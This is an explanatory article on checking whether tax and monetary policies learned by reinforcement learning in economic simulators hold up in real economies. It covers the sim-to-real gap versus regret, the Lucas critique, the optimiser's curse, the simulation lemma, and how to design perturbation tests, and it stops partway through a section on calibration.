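# Testing whether economic policies learned in simulation will hold up in the real world

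## How economic policies are learned in simulators, and what can be lost on leaving them

An economic simulator is a computer program that runs an artificial economy, so that researchers can try out a policy without imposing it on anyone. Governments get few chances to experiment with a tax system or an interest-rate rule, and historical data cover only the policies that countries adopted. In a simulator, researchers can rerun the same decade under different tax schedules as often as their computing budget allows. In recent years they have also used machine-learning algorithms to search for good policies in simulators, including tax schedules and central-bank rules. The simulator alone cannot show whether such a policy would do any good in a real economy.

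### What an economic simulator contains

The *agents* are the simulated people, firms or regional governments. The *planner* is the actor that sets economic policy, such as a government choosing tax rates. The *state* is the full description of the economy at one moment, including who owns what, which offers are open on the market and which tax rates apply. The simulation runs in discrete *steps*. At each step the agents (and, less often, the planner) observe part of the state and act, and the program computes the next state from their actions.

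*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) studied income tax in Gather-Trade-Build, a toy economy of this sort. Four or ten agents move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade both for coins, and build houses. Each house earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on the builder's fixed skill. One run lasts 1,000 steps, or ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year the planner sets a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end the program collects the tax and shares the revenue equally among the agents. The planner sees every agent's holdings and the market prices but not the agents' skill, much as a tax office sees incomes but not talent.

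Central banks mostly use a different kind of model, the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. "Dynamic" means that today's choices depend on what people expect tomorrow, "stochastic" means that random shocks hit the economy, and "general equilibrium" means that the modeller solves for all prices and quantities together so that every market clears. Often one representative household stands in for all households. *ABIDES-Economist* (2024), a paper on a newer kind of simulator, notes that central banks use DSGE models for forecasting and policy analysis, and that these models rely on linearisation. Economists replace the true curves with straight lines near the economy's resting point, which works well for small disturbances but is doubtful far from that point.

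An agent-based model has no such solving step. The program simulates many different households and firms individually, and totals such as output and inflation come out of their interactions, whether or not markets clear. *BeforeIT.jl* (2025), which presents software for models of this type, notes that they require more computing and more extensive calibration. Policy institutions increasingly use agent-based models, but *Reinforcement Learning for Economic Policy* (2022), a review, found DSGE models far more common in policy work, despite their difficulty in modelling crashes and crises.

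Some researchers fit a statistical model to past data instead of using economic theory. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes one case, in which Hinterlang and Taenzer fitted transition equations to US quarterly data from 1987 to 2007, using a neural network in one version. They then trained an interest-rate rule using the fitted equations as the simulated economy.

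*Calibration* means choosing a simulator's parameters so that its output matches data. How much it achieves depends on which data the modeller matches. Zheng and colleagues set the skills and labour costs in Gather-Trade-Build so that the agents' income distribution roughly resembled that of the United States in 2018. For tax policy, the most important thing to get right is how much less people work when the rate goes up. Matching the income distribution constrains this only weakly, because quite different responses can be consistent with the same distribution.

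A simulator fitted to historical records can also become inaccurate when the real system later changes. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers mostly at Amazon, examines this change, which they call drift. If there is no drift, none of the data-gathering strategies they compare improves on the policy that is best in the simulator. The value of that policy can fall once the system drifts.

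### How reinforcement learning finds a policy

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to find a policy that earns a high score, called the reward. A policy is a rule that maps observations to actions, usually a neural network with many adjustable weights. The algorithm runs the policy in the simulator, adds up the reward it earns, and adjusts the weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely. It repeats this, often for many millions of steps. From here on, *learned policy* means a rule found this way that maps what a government or central bank observes to what it does.

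The older method in economics is dynamic programming, which uses the model's equations to work out the best action in every possible state. It needs those equations in explicit form, and it becomes unworkable as the number of states grows. Reinforcement learning needs only a program that simulates the economy. Where both methods work, reinforcement learning offers little advantage. On a small textbook growth model, Rawat measured an average return of 45.86 for dynamic programming and 45.82 for the better of two reinforcement-learning algorithms. The reason to use reinforcement learning is to study economies too large or too complicated for dynamic programming. For those economies, researchers usually have no exact answer to compare with, and the algorithm learns about the economy only from the simulator. Rawat lists this reliance on accurate simulators as a limitation of all the method's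 results.

Taxation adds a complication, since people change what they do when the tax changes. (The economist Robert Lucas made this a famous objection to forecasting policy effects from past data.) A planner that trained against agents with fixed habits would learn to tax people who never react. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, the first version of the work, therefore used two levels of learning. Each agent learns to maximise its own utility, which rises with its coins $C$ and falls with its accumulated labour $L$:

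$$u = \frac{C^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta} - L, \qquad \eta > 0$$

The parameter $\eta$ controls how quickly the value of an extra coin falls as an agent accumulates more coins. The planner learns to maximise *social welfare*, a single number measuring how well the economy is doing. In the 2020 paper, this was equality times productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality is one minus a rescaled Gini index, which is 1 when all agents hold the same amount and 0 when one agent holds everything. Social welfare is therefore 400 if four agents have 100 coins each, but zero if one has 600 and the others have none.

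Learning at both levels at once is unstable, because each side keeps changing the problem that the other is trying to solve. Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by staging the training:

1. The agents first learn to work and trade with no taxes at all.
2. Taxes then come in under a ceiling on the marginal rate, which rises from 10% to 100% over the first 54 million of 400 million training samples.
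3. An extra term in the planner's objective, entropy regularisation, keeps its choices partly random, so that the agents meet many different tax schedules and the planner does not settle too early.

From then on the agents adapt to the tax and the tax adapts to the agents until both settle down.

In the main result, the learned policy scored 16% higher than the best competing tax, which followed a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. That formula computes optimal rates from the income distribution and the elasticity of income, which is how strongly incomes respond to tax rates. Compared with an economy with no taxes, the learned policy raised equality by 47% and cut productivity by 11%. The agents also learned, without being programmed to, to lower their total tax bill by concentrating their income in some years and earning little in others. The learned policy still scored higher than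 the competing taxes.

In the 2022 version, the gain over Saez on the same measure was 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten. A stronger baseline may explain part of the smaller gain, though the two versions also differ in other ways. The 2020 version estimated the elasticity for the Saez formula by regression on simulated data, while the 2022 version searched for the elasticity that made the formula perform best. In the four-agent world, that elasticity was about 3, whereas a regression would have given 0.87. The 2022 version also tested the basic method in a one-step economy that satisfies Saez's assumptions, and the learned policy was almost identical to his optimum.

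Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they did not endorse the schedule for the real economy, although they had tried one of their learned schedules on paid human players. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), a preprint of the later version, added that its conclusions applied to no specific real economy. In 2022 they called the results a first step, "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy". Rawat's verdict is "suggestive rather than decisive", partly because the ranking of taxes depends on the chosen welfare measure and partly because real people can respond in ways that the simulator leaves out. Agents in Gather-Trade-Build, for example, can shift income between years but cannot evade tax by hiding it.

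Later work used more data and larger populations, and reported larger gains. Hinterlang and Taenzer's interest-rate rules cut the central bank's loss, a penalty for missing its targets, by more than 35% compared with common rules and with the rates the Federal Reserve actually set. According to Rawat, Mi and colleagues reported a nineteen-fold improvement in output per head over the 2022 US income tax schedule, in a simulator calibrated to US data. That is not credible as a forecast of what new tax rates would do to American output. Ranking policies by such figures may still give the correct order, so reliable ranking and reliable forecasting need separate definitions.

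### The simulation-to-real gap and regret

Write $W(p, M)$ for the social welfare that policy $p$ produces in economy $M$. Let $S$ be the simulator and $R$ the real world. The *simulation-to-real gap* of a policy is

$$G(p) = W(p, S) - W(p, R)$$

It is positive when the policy did better in the simulator than it does in the world. *Regret* is the welfare that a government loses by using $p$ instead of the best policy for the economy that is actually there:

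$$\text{Regret}(p) = \max_q W(q, R) - W(p, R)$$

"Best" here means best within some class of policies, which needs to be specified. Zheng and colleagues, for instance, searched only over tax rates for fixed income brackets.

The literature does not use these terms consistently. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, use "reality gap" for the difference between the two environments and "performance gap" for the absolute difference in one policy's score between them. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) instead defines the "sim-to-real gap" by comparing a policy with the best one in the real world, which is regret. Parikh and colleagues use "regret" for a comparison with the best *fixed* policy over the whole period. A claim that a policy has "a small gap" therefore means little until one knows which quantity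 was computed. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) adds the sensible condition that the same measure must apply in the same way in simulation and in the real world. This is harder to satisfy for a government than for a robot, because there is no obvious way to convert coins in a grid world into the welfare of a country.

The gap is the more intuitive quantity, but it is a poor guide to which policy to choose. The two situations that follow use invented numbers. In both, a government must choose between a learned policy and an existing baseline, and the best attainable welfare in the real world is 105.

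| Situation | Policy | Welfare in simulator | Welfare in world | Gap | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Learned | 120 | 95 | 25 | 10 |
| A | Baseline | 100 | 90 | 10 | 15 |
| B | Learned | 103 | 98 | 5 | 7 |
| B | Baseline | 100 | 101 | −1 | 4 |

The government should adopt the learned policy in situation A, even though the simulator badly overstated how well the policy would perform. In situation B, it should keep its current policy, even though the simulator's estimate for the learned policy was nearly right.

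A line of algebra shows why. For a learned policy $\ell$ and a baseline $b$,

$$W(\ell, R) - W(b, R) = [W(\ell, S) - W(b, S)] - [G(\ell) - G(b)]$$

The learned policy stays ahead exactly when its lead in the simulator is larger than the *difference* between the two gaps. An error of any size cancels out if it inflates both policies equally. The learned policy stays ahead in situation A, where its lead is 20 and the difference is 15, but not in situation B, where its lead is 3 and the difference is 6. The left-hand side is also the baseline's regret minus the learned policy's regret, so comparing two policies does not require knowing the best attainable welfare, which nobody knows in a real economy.

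Minimising the gap for its own sake would be a mistake, although Aljalbout and colleagues make this the formal objective of transfer. A tax so heavy that everybody stops working has a negligible gap, because it scores close to zero in both the simulator and the world, but its regret is enormous.

There is some reason to expect the learned policy to lose more than the baseline on leaving the simulator. The baseline usually comes from a statute book or a formula, while the algorithm selected the learned policy for its high score in this particular simulator. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) calls it inevitable that such an algorithm will find and exploit small inaccuracies. How much this happens in an economic simulator depends on which inaccuracies it has.

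Four kinds of error matter here, and they overlap. For example, noisy data usually leads to wrong parameters. *Noisy data* means that the statistics used for calibration contain measurement or sampling error, as when survey respondents misreport their incomes. *Parameter error* means that the simulator has the right equations but the wrong numbers, such as an elasticity of 0.9 when the true value is 0.3. *Structural misspecification* means that the equations themselves are wrong, so no choice of numbers can fix them, as when a tax model leaves out evasion but is applied to a country where people hide income. *Behavioural difference* means that real people respond to the policy differently from the simulated agents, perhaps acting out of habit or spite where the agents calculate.

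## How errors in a simulator mislead the policy trained in it

An error in a simulator harms a learned policy mainly through training. The planner earns too much or too little reward for some action compared with the real economy, and the algorithm adjusts the policy accordingly. Some of these errors are hard to notice because the simulator still fits past data well.

### A checklist of errors

*Noisy or revised data* cause errors both during calibration and when the policy is in use. Suppose a modeller estimates how much households spend out of an extra dollar of income, and the households misreport their incomes at random. If the variance of the reporting error is a quarter of the variance of true income, the estimated response will be 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, of the true one. The planner will then underestimate how much transfers stimulate spending. Once in use, the policy has to work from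 official statistics, which are published early and revised later, a problem that has hurt central banks' decisions. A policy trained on exact figures reacts at full strength to movements that later revisions remove.

Even perfect records can be *too little data*. Hinterlang and Taenzer fitted their simulated economy to about 80 quarters of US data, which include two complete recessions and no banking crisis on the scale of 2008. The fitted equations extrapolate to conditions that the data hardly cover, so a policy that steers the economy into such conditions earns rewards that no observation supports. A longer record helps only if the economy worked the same way throughout. Robert Lucas noted in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that forecasters of his day rarely used the available data from 1929 to 1946, although in theory those extreme years should have made their estimates more precise.

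A small tax model shows how wrong parameters can mislead a policy. Suppose taxable income is $100(1-t)^e$, where $t$ is a flat tax rate and $e$ is the elasticity, and the planner aims only to maximize revenue. Revenue is $100\,t(1-t)^e$, which is highest at $t = 1/(1+e)$.

| Elasticity in simulator | True elasticity | Learned tax rate | Revenue in simulator | Revenue in world | Best possible revenue | Gap | Regret |
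|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 50% | 25.0 | 42.0 | 53.5 | −17.0 | 11.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 80% | 53.5 | 16.0 | 25.0 | 37.5 | 9.0 |

A government that overestimates the elasticity collects far more revenue than the simulator predicted, so it has no obvious reason to complain. Yet it forgoes more revenue than the government whose receipts fall far short of the forecast. Revenue above the forecast is therefore no proof that the parameters were good enough.

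A simulator with *a missing mechanism* leaves out a cost or benefit of some action. Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and Balch (2024), in *Empirical Equilibria in Agent-based Economic systems with Learning agents*, point out that an earlier simulator by Curry and colleagues left out the risk that firms run by holding unsold goods. In their own simulator, firms bear a cost proportional to the price and quantity of what they fail to sell. Without such a cost, a production subsidy would look too attractive, because firms could pile up stock without penalty. Calibration can hide an omission by shifting its effect onto a parameter in the model. If reported income falls after a tax rise because people hide income, the whole fall will appear as people working less in a model without tax evasion.

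Many simulators also *treat effects as constant when they fade or grow*. Suppose a hiring subsidy costs 5 a year and brings benefits of 10 in its first year. If the simulator holds the benefit at 10, the subsidy gains a net 50 over ten years, and the planner learns never to withdraw it. If the benefit really shrinks by 30% a year, the subsidy loses a net 18 or so over the same period, and the best plan is to stop after two years with a gain of 7. A simulator can make this error and still forecast well in the short term. Lucas discusses a model by Cooley and Prescott in which the economy's parameters take a small random step each period. A forecaster who keeps re-estimating them can predict the next quarter well, but the uncertainty about long-run outcomes grows without limit.

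The last item on the checklist is *objectives wrongly inferred from past behaviour*. Simulated agents need an objective to maximise, and inverse reinforcement learning methods infer people's objectives from what they do. Each method assumes something about how objectives produce behaviour. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) analysed the three standard assumptions, which are that people act optimally, that they choose better actions with higher probability (Boltzmann rationality), and that they act as randomly as is compatible with doing well (causal entropy maximisation). They counted an inferred objective as close enough if it had the same optimal policies as the true one or, more strictly, ranked all policies in the same order. The optimality assumption was highly sensitive to error, Boltzmann rationality tolerated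 at least moderate error, and causal entropy maximisation lay in between. None of the three was robust to a wrong model of how actions change the world, or to a wrong discount factor, the number by which a person scales down a reward for each period of waiting. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so observing people for longer would not help.

A simulator with the wrong discount factor can reproduce people's current behaviour and still mislead a planner about a new policy. Suppose a worker saves little for a pension 30 years away. She may care little about pension income, or she may discount the future heavily. If her true discount factor is 0.90 a year and the modeller assumes 0.96, these compound over 30 years to 0.042 and 0.29, so the modeller infers that she values pension income only a seventh as much as she really does. The simulated worker then behaves exactly like the real one, as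 long as pensions start after 30 years. If the planner considers a scheme that pays out after 10 years, the real worker gives each dollar a weight of 0.35 but the simulated one gives it a weight of 0.10, and the planner wrongly concludes that hardly anyone would join.

### Observation, action, transition and reward

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts differences between simulation and reality into four categories, according to the part of the decision problem in which they occur. The paper is about software agents built on large AI models, but the categories come from older work on reinforcement learning and also fit an economic planner.

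| Gap | What differs between simulator and world | Example for a government | Errors from the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | What the policy observes | First estimates of output differ from the final ones | Noisy or revised data |
| Action | What happens to a decision on its way into effect | Parliament passes a tax change late and adds exemptions | A missing mechanism, if it concerns implementation |
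| Transition | How the economy moves from one period to the next | The effect of a hiring subsidy fades | All six, including data noise that distorts calibration |
| Reward | How the score relates to what people want | The welfare measure uses preferences that people do not hold | Wrongly inferred objectives |

Most of the checklist concerns transitions, and a modeller who thinks only about parameters will probably consider nothing else. The action gap is easy to overlook. In Gather-Trade-Build, the planner's tax rates take effect at once and every agent pays in full. Real tax laws involve all three causes of the gap that Liu and colleagues list: coarser or finer control than the simulator allows, imperfect execution, and delay. The categories also overlap. A delayed tax cut changes what happens in the economy, which changes the reward even if the welfare measure itself is sound.

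### The Lucas critique

Some parameters are correct until the government acts on them. Lucas wrote the standard economic model of his time as

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the state of the economy, $x_t$ the government's policy settings, $\varepsilon_t$ random shocks, and $\theta$ the parameters that economists estimated from past data. To evaluate a new policy, they changed $x$ and kept $\theta$ as it was. Lucas objected that $\theta$ summarises how people chose to behave given the policy they expected. A different policy rule gives them reason to behave differently, so $\theta$ is itself a function of the rule. The estimates may be perfectly accurate for the old policy and still be wrong for the new one.

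His example of an investment tax credit shows how large the error can be. Hall and Jorgenson had estimated how tax changes affect firms' purchases of equipment, and their method treated every change as permanent. Governments often use such credits temporarily, to pull investment forward in a slump. Let $q$ be the probability that a credit now absent is introduced next year, $p$ the probability that a credit now in force continues, $r$ the cost of capital and $\delta$ the rate at which equipment wears out. In Lucas's model, the increase in investment when the credit comes in is proportional to

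$$1 + r + (q-p)(1-\delta)$$

For a credit that firms believe to be rare but permanent ($q$ near 0, $p$ near 1), this comes to $r+\delta$, or 0.29 with Lucas's values of 0.14 and 0.15. For a credit that is usually absent for five years and then lasts one year ($q = 0.2$, $p = 0$), it is 1.31, about 4.5 times as much. In the most extreme case the ratio is about 7. Firms that expect the credit to lapse hurry to buy before it does. Lucas conceded that more realistic investment delays would probably lower the ratio somewhat. The firms and their technology are the same in every case, and only the government's rule for granting the credit differs.

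Lucas made the same argument about the Phillips curve, the historical tendency for output to be high when inflation is high. In his model, sellers see their own price but not the general price level, so they mistake part of any unexpected inflation for stronger demand for their own product and produce more. As long as average inflation stays steady, the data show a stable trade-off between inflation and output. If the central bank permanently raises average inflation by two percentage points, sellers come to expect it and output returns to its original level. But in a simulator that contains only the fitted trade-off, output stays higher, so a planner rewarded for output will learn to raise inflation.

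The critique applies most directly to simulators that consist of equations fitted to past data, such as Hinterlang and Taenzer's. The Federal Reserve's past policy helped shape the relations in their data, and the learned rule would replace that policy. How much this matters depends on how far the new rule departs from the old one and on whether people notice the change. Lucas thought economists could assess stable, well-understood rules but not improvised measures. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

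### Agents that re-optimise, and how the critique returns

The usual reply to Lucas is to simulate people who reconsider their choices when the policy changes. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models*, an early example from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, kept two existing models of the US economy but let the expectations in them respond to each new rule for money growth. The AI Economist's two-level training goes further because its agents relearn their whole behaviour.

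*ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) turns that idea into a general framework. It treats policy design as a Stackelberg game, in which the government moves first as the leader and households respond as followers. Each household's network receives the current tax parameters among its inputs, so it can change its behaviour when taxes change without being retrained. Training alternates between improving the households' responses to the government and improving the government's taxes given those responses.

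In Evans and colleagues' tax example, the government sets the level and progressivity of taxes on income and assets, and households choose how much to work and save. The learned taxes raised total household welfare well above that of an economy without taxes, though that is an easy baseline to beat. Households worked less, saved less and consumed more than before. Agents with fixed habits could not have changed in these ways, so the example answers part of the Lucas critique. Evans and colleagues' claim that their method "helps mitigate" the critique is about as strong as anyone could make.

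The critique returns when the agents re-optimise the wrong thing. Every household in the example maximises

$$\log c - \frac{h^{1+\zeta}}{1+\zeta}$$

where $c$ is consumption and $h$ hours of work. With this formula, the elasticity of hours with respect to a temporary wage change is $1/\zeta$. A modeller who sets $\zeta$ to 1 when the true value is 3 has made labour supply three times too responsive. The households will still adapt to every tax the planner tries, but by the wrong amount each time.

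Error can also come from the rule by which simulated agents learn. Dwarakanath and colleagues trained the agents of one simulated economy by two methods. In the first, all agents learned at the same time, each ignoring that the others were learning too. The second, called Policy Space Response Oracles, kept a collection of strategies for each agent. It repeatedly computed an equilibrium among these strategies, trained one agent at a time to respond to that equilibrium, and added the resulting strategy to the collection. Households trained by the second method worked more hours at the firms where they were most skilled, and its agents had less to gain in total from switching individually to the other method's strategies. A planner trained against one population would therefore have faced different responses from the other, even though the preferences and the economy were identical. Neither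 method may resemble how people learn about a tax reform, which they may do over several years from payslips and what others tell them.

A modeller can try to fit the learning rule to human data. Evans and colleagues did this for a laboratory market in which people predicted prices. They gave each simulated trader a cost of processing information and adjusted those costs until simulated prices resembled the experimental ones. This reduced the mean absolute error to 0.005, from 0.013 with fully rational traders. But the costs are additional parameters estimated under the conditions before the policy, and people may well pay closer attention once a policy raises the stakes.

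According to Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed that Lucas's method for evaluating policy is open to his own critique. People who have seen a government change its rules have reason to expect further changes, but the method treats the new rule as final. Grossman proposes modelling the government's choice of policy as well. A simulator built this way would need agents that forecast what the planner will do next as well as observe its current tax rates.

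### Why optimisation makes errors worse

A policy can score highly in a simulator because it is good or because errors in the simulator inflate its score. The training algorithm keeps whatever scores highly and can't distinguish between the two cases. The more policies it tries, the more likely it is that error inflated the highest score.

Suppose a simulator scores 100 policies that would all produce the same welfare in the real world, and each score has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each policy's score is correct on average, but the highest of the 100 scores tends to be too high. The probability that all 100 errors lie below some value $x$ is $\Phi(x)^{100}$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a single error does, and this is small unless $x$ is well above 2. The largest error averages about 2.5, by an approximation formula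 in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. With 10 policies it would average about 1.5. This average grows slowly with the number of policies $n$ and never exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, which is about 5.3 for a million policies.

Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. In the example, the gap is 2.5 standard deviations, but the regret is zero because all 100 policies are equally good. Suppose the government compares the winner with a baseline policy that has the same true welfare and was taken from existing law without a search. The baseline's expected error is zero, so the winner leads by 2.5 standard deviations on average without being any better. A researcher who reports that lead as an improvement is reporting the effect of the search. Adopting the learned policy on this evidence could do real harm if it costs money to introduce or differs from the baseline in ways the welfare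 measure ignores.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the policies differ more in true welfare. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to *The Optimizer's Curse* gives figures for a choice among three options. When the options are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. When each option is one standard deviation better than the next, the average shortfall is 0.54, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At a separation of three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. (The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in its simulation model.) A learned policy with a large lead is therefore less suspect than one that narrowly beat a thousand rivals, provided that the errors are small compared with the lead.

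The assumption of independent errors is unrealistic for policies scored in the same simulator, because one wrong elasticity affects the scores of all of them. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, each error consists of a part common to all policies and a part of its own. The common part raises or lowers every score equally, so it cannot affect which policy wins, and it averages zero. The expected overrating of the winner becomes

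$$2.5 \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

which is about 1.8 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.8 for a correlation of 0.9. If the baseline shares the common part, that part also cancels out of the comparison.

Correlated errors are reassuring only when the correlation extends to all the policies, including the baseline. For example, a wrong elasticity inflates the scores of high-tax policies but may hardly affect low-tax ones. The errors are then highly correlated within each group but not between them, and the search will favour whichever group has inflated scores. A baseline close to current practice will often be in a different group from the learned policy. The calibration data also come from current practice, so the simulator is likely to be most accurate for the baseline.

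Running the simulation more times does not correct errors in the simulator itself. Part of the error in a policy's score comes from random events, such as which agents start near the stone, and averaging over more runs reduces it. But a wrong elasticity is the same in every run, so its effect remains after averaging. Researchers who select a policy on one set of random seeds and test it on another can therefore find out whether its score depended on chance, but not whether the elasticity is right.

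Reinforcement learning is also more dangerous than a draw of 100 policies, because when a small change to the policy raises the score, the algorithm makes more changes of that kind. It can therefore reach policies that the simulator overrates even when it starts some distance from them. The same kind of search led the agents in the AI Economist to bunch their income, which real taxpayers can also do. The search would have found a programming mistake in the simulated tax code just as readily, and a planner would have built its policy on that mistake. Some researchers now train simulators to resist such exploitation.

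### The simulation lemma and its limits

A standard theorem in reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma, limits how far a simulator can be wrong about a policy. Suppose the reward in each period lies between 0 and $r_{\max}$, and each period's reward counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. Let $\varepsilon_r$ be the simulator's largest error in the reward for any state and action. Let $\varepsilon_P$ be its largest error in transition probabilities, meaning the biggest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the world attach to any event in the next period. If $W$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards, then for every policy $p$

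$$|W(p,S) - W(p,R)| \le \frac{\varepsilon_r}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_P\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The first term adds up the reward error over the horizon, which is effectively $1/(1-\gamma)$ periods long. The second contains the square of the horizon because a wrong transition can occur in every period, and each one can put the economy on a path whose entire remaining value is wrong by as much as $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The theorem also limits regret. The simulator can overestimate the value of the policy that scores highest in it by at most the bound, and underestimate the value of the truly best policy by at most the same amount, so the highest-scoring policy's regret is at most twice the bound.

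In economic applications the bound is usually too loose to use. In a quarterly model with $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards between 0 and 1, and no error in the reward, total welfare lies between 0 and 100. If the transition probabilities are wrong by at most 0.01, which would be unusually accurate for an economic model, the bound is 99, so it rules out almost nothing. To guarantee an error below 1, the probabilities would have to be wrong by at most about 0.0001, and 80 quarters of data could never establish that.

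The bound is so large partly because of how the theorem measures error. Suppose the simulator's forecast of next quarter's inflation is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and its centre is off by 0.1 points. Few central bankers would worry about an error that small, yet $\varepsilon_P$ is already 0.08 and the bound is nearly 800, eight times the largest welfare possible. The theorem also assumes that every error pushes the economy in the most damaging direction, although many real errors offset one another. Finally, it bounds each policy's gap separately, but the choice between two policies depends on the difference between their gaps.

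Theorists can tighten the bound by using the average error over the states a policy visits instead of the largest error. This works best for a policy already in force, because the historical record consists of the states it visits. A learned policy leads the economy into different states, and training favours states where the simulator's rewards are too high. The average error on past data can therefore be small even when the error under the learned policy is large.

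## Designing a perturbation test: what to change, how far, and what to compare

The simulation lemma is too loose to show whether a particular policy would still be worth adopting if, for example, people responded to taxes twice as strongly as the modeller assumed. In a perturbation test, a researcher checks this by changing the simulator and running the policy in it again. The result depends heavily on which parameters the researcher changes, how far and in what combinations, whether they retrain the policy, and what they compare it with.

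The flat-tax model from the previous section is simple enough to illustrate all of these decisions. Revenue at tax rate $t$ is now $t(1-t)^e$, as a fraction of what people would earn without the tax. The learned policy is the 80% rate, which was learned in a simulator where the elasticity $e$ is 0.25. The baseline is an existing tax of 50%. In that simulator, the learned rate raises 0.535 and the baseline 0.420.

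### Which parameters to change

A parameter belongs in the test if an error in it could change which policy does better. A large effect on welfare is not enough. Let $B$ be the total income that people would earn untaxed, so that revenue in dollars is $B\,t(1-t)^e$. If the modeller overestimates $B$ by 50%, the simulator overstates the revenue from every tax rate by 50%. But the learned rate's revenue divided by the baseline's is

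$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2^e}{0.5 \times 0.5^e} = 1.6 \times 0.4^e$$

which does not contain $B$ at all. A tester who ranked parameters by their effect on revenue would spend much of the computing budget on one that cannot affect the decision.

The quantity to analyse is therefore the learned policy's lead over the baseline, as a difference or a ratio. Similarly, the European Commission asks for uncertainty estimates in its guidelines on regulation because uncertainty "could change the ranking and conclusions about the policy options", according to *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (Newman, Naha and colleagues, 2025).

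Analyses of economic agent-based models mostly use other outputs. In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024) calibrated seven parameters of a large macroeconomic model because these seemed to improve its forecasts most. Choosing parameters this way makes sense for forecasting, but for a policy test it could miss the most important ones, because a parameter that governs how people respond to a new tax may have almost no effect on forecasts made under the old one.

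Whether a parameter looks important can depend on which output is measured. Blando, Fagiolo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model*, varied twelve parameters of a well-known model in which firms innovate, borrow from banks and forecast demand by rules of thumb. They tried six values of a parameter for how much capital or reserves banks must hold. By the end of the run, unemployment differed significantly between all 15 pairs of values, but the market share of the firm they tracked hardly changed.

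It is natural to start with the parameters that describe how outcomes respond to the policy. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) varied how strongly infections and unemployment respond to pandemic restrictions in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*. A tester can also include some missing mechanisms by adding a parameter that is zero in the calibrated simulator. In the tax model, for example, people could hide a share $at$ of their income, which grows with the tax rate $t$. Revenue is then $t(1-t)^e(1-at)$, and setting $a = 0$ gives the original simulator. If no added parameter can represent an error, the tester has to run the policy in a different model.

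### How far to change them

Testers often vary parameters by a round percentage. With a range of plus or minus 50%, $e$ runs from 0.125 to 0.375, and the learned rate beats the baseline throughout, by 0.196 at the low end and 0.052 at the high end. At $e = 0.6$, it raises less than the baseline, 0.305 compared with 0.330. A tester who stopped at 50% would call the policy robust and miss this loss, which a test extending to 150% would include. Choosing between the two ranges requires evidence about $e$.

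Economists have estimated this elasticity many times, usually by comparing taxpayers whose rates changed by different amounts in a reform. Saez, Slemrod and Giertz reviewed the estimates in *The Elasticity of Taxable Income with Respect to Marginal Tax Rates* (2012) and put the best of them between 0.12 and 0.40. At 0.40, the learned rate still raises more than the baseline, 0.420 to 0.379. Gruber and Saez, in *The Elasticity of Taxable Income* (2002), found about 0.4 overall but 0.57 for Americans with incomes above $100,000. At 0.57, the learned rate raises less than the baseline, 0.320 to 0.337. Feldstein's study of the 1986 US tax reform, *The Effect of Marginal Tax Rates on Taxable Income* (1995), gave an elasticity of at least 1, where the learned rate raises 0.16 and the baseline 0.25. Later researchers have mostly regarded this estimate as too high, partly because top incomes were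 rising for other reasons at the time.

The round range of plus or minus 50% therefore happens to be close to the range in the 2012 review, and the learned rate passes on both, though not by a comfortable margin. A credible estimate for high earners reverses the result, and high earners pay a large share of income tax. The estimates also come from reforms at rates well below 80% (the 1986 reform cut the top US rate from 50% to 28%). Nobody knows whether the same elasticity would apply at 80%, where each hidden dollar would save far more tax. A careful tester would extend the range to at least 0.6 and explain why.

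Many parameters in a large simulator have no published estimates, so the modeller has to infer them by fitting the simulator to data. Bayesian calibration gives a range of plausible values for each parameter, which shows how uncertain the estimate is, whereas a single best-fitting value does not. The modeller starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the values considered plausible in advance, and combines it with the data to get an updated distribution, the *posterior*. Wiese and colleagues did this for 38 countries. For Austria, they allowed each of four parameters to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The posterior for the influence of a firm's workforce on its production target had a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of about 0.14. For the influence of its capital stock, the mean was 0.18 and the standard deviation about 0.17.

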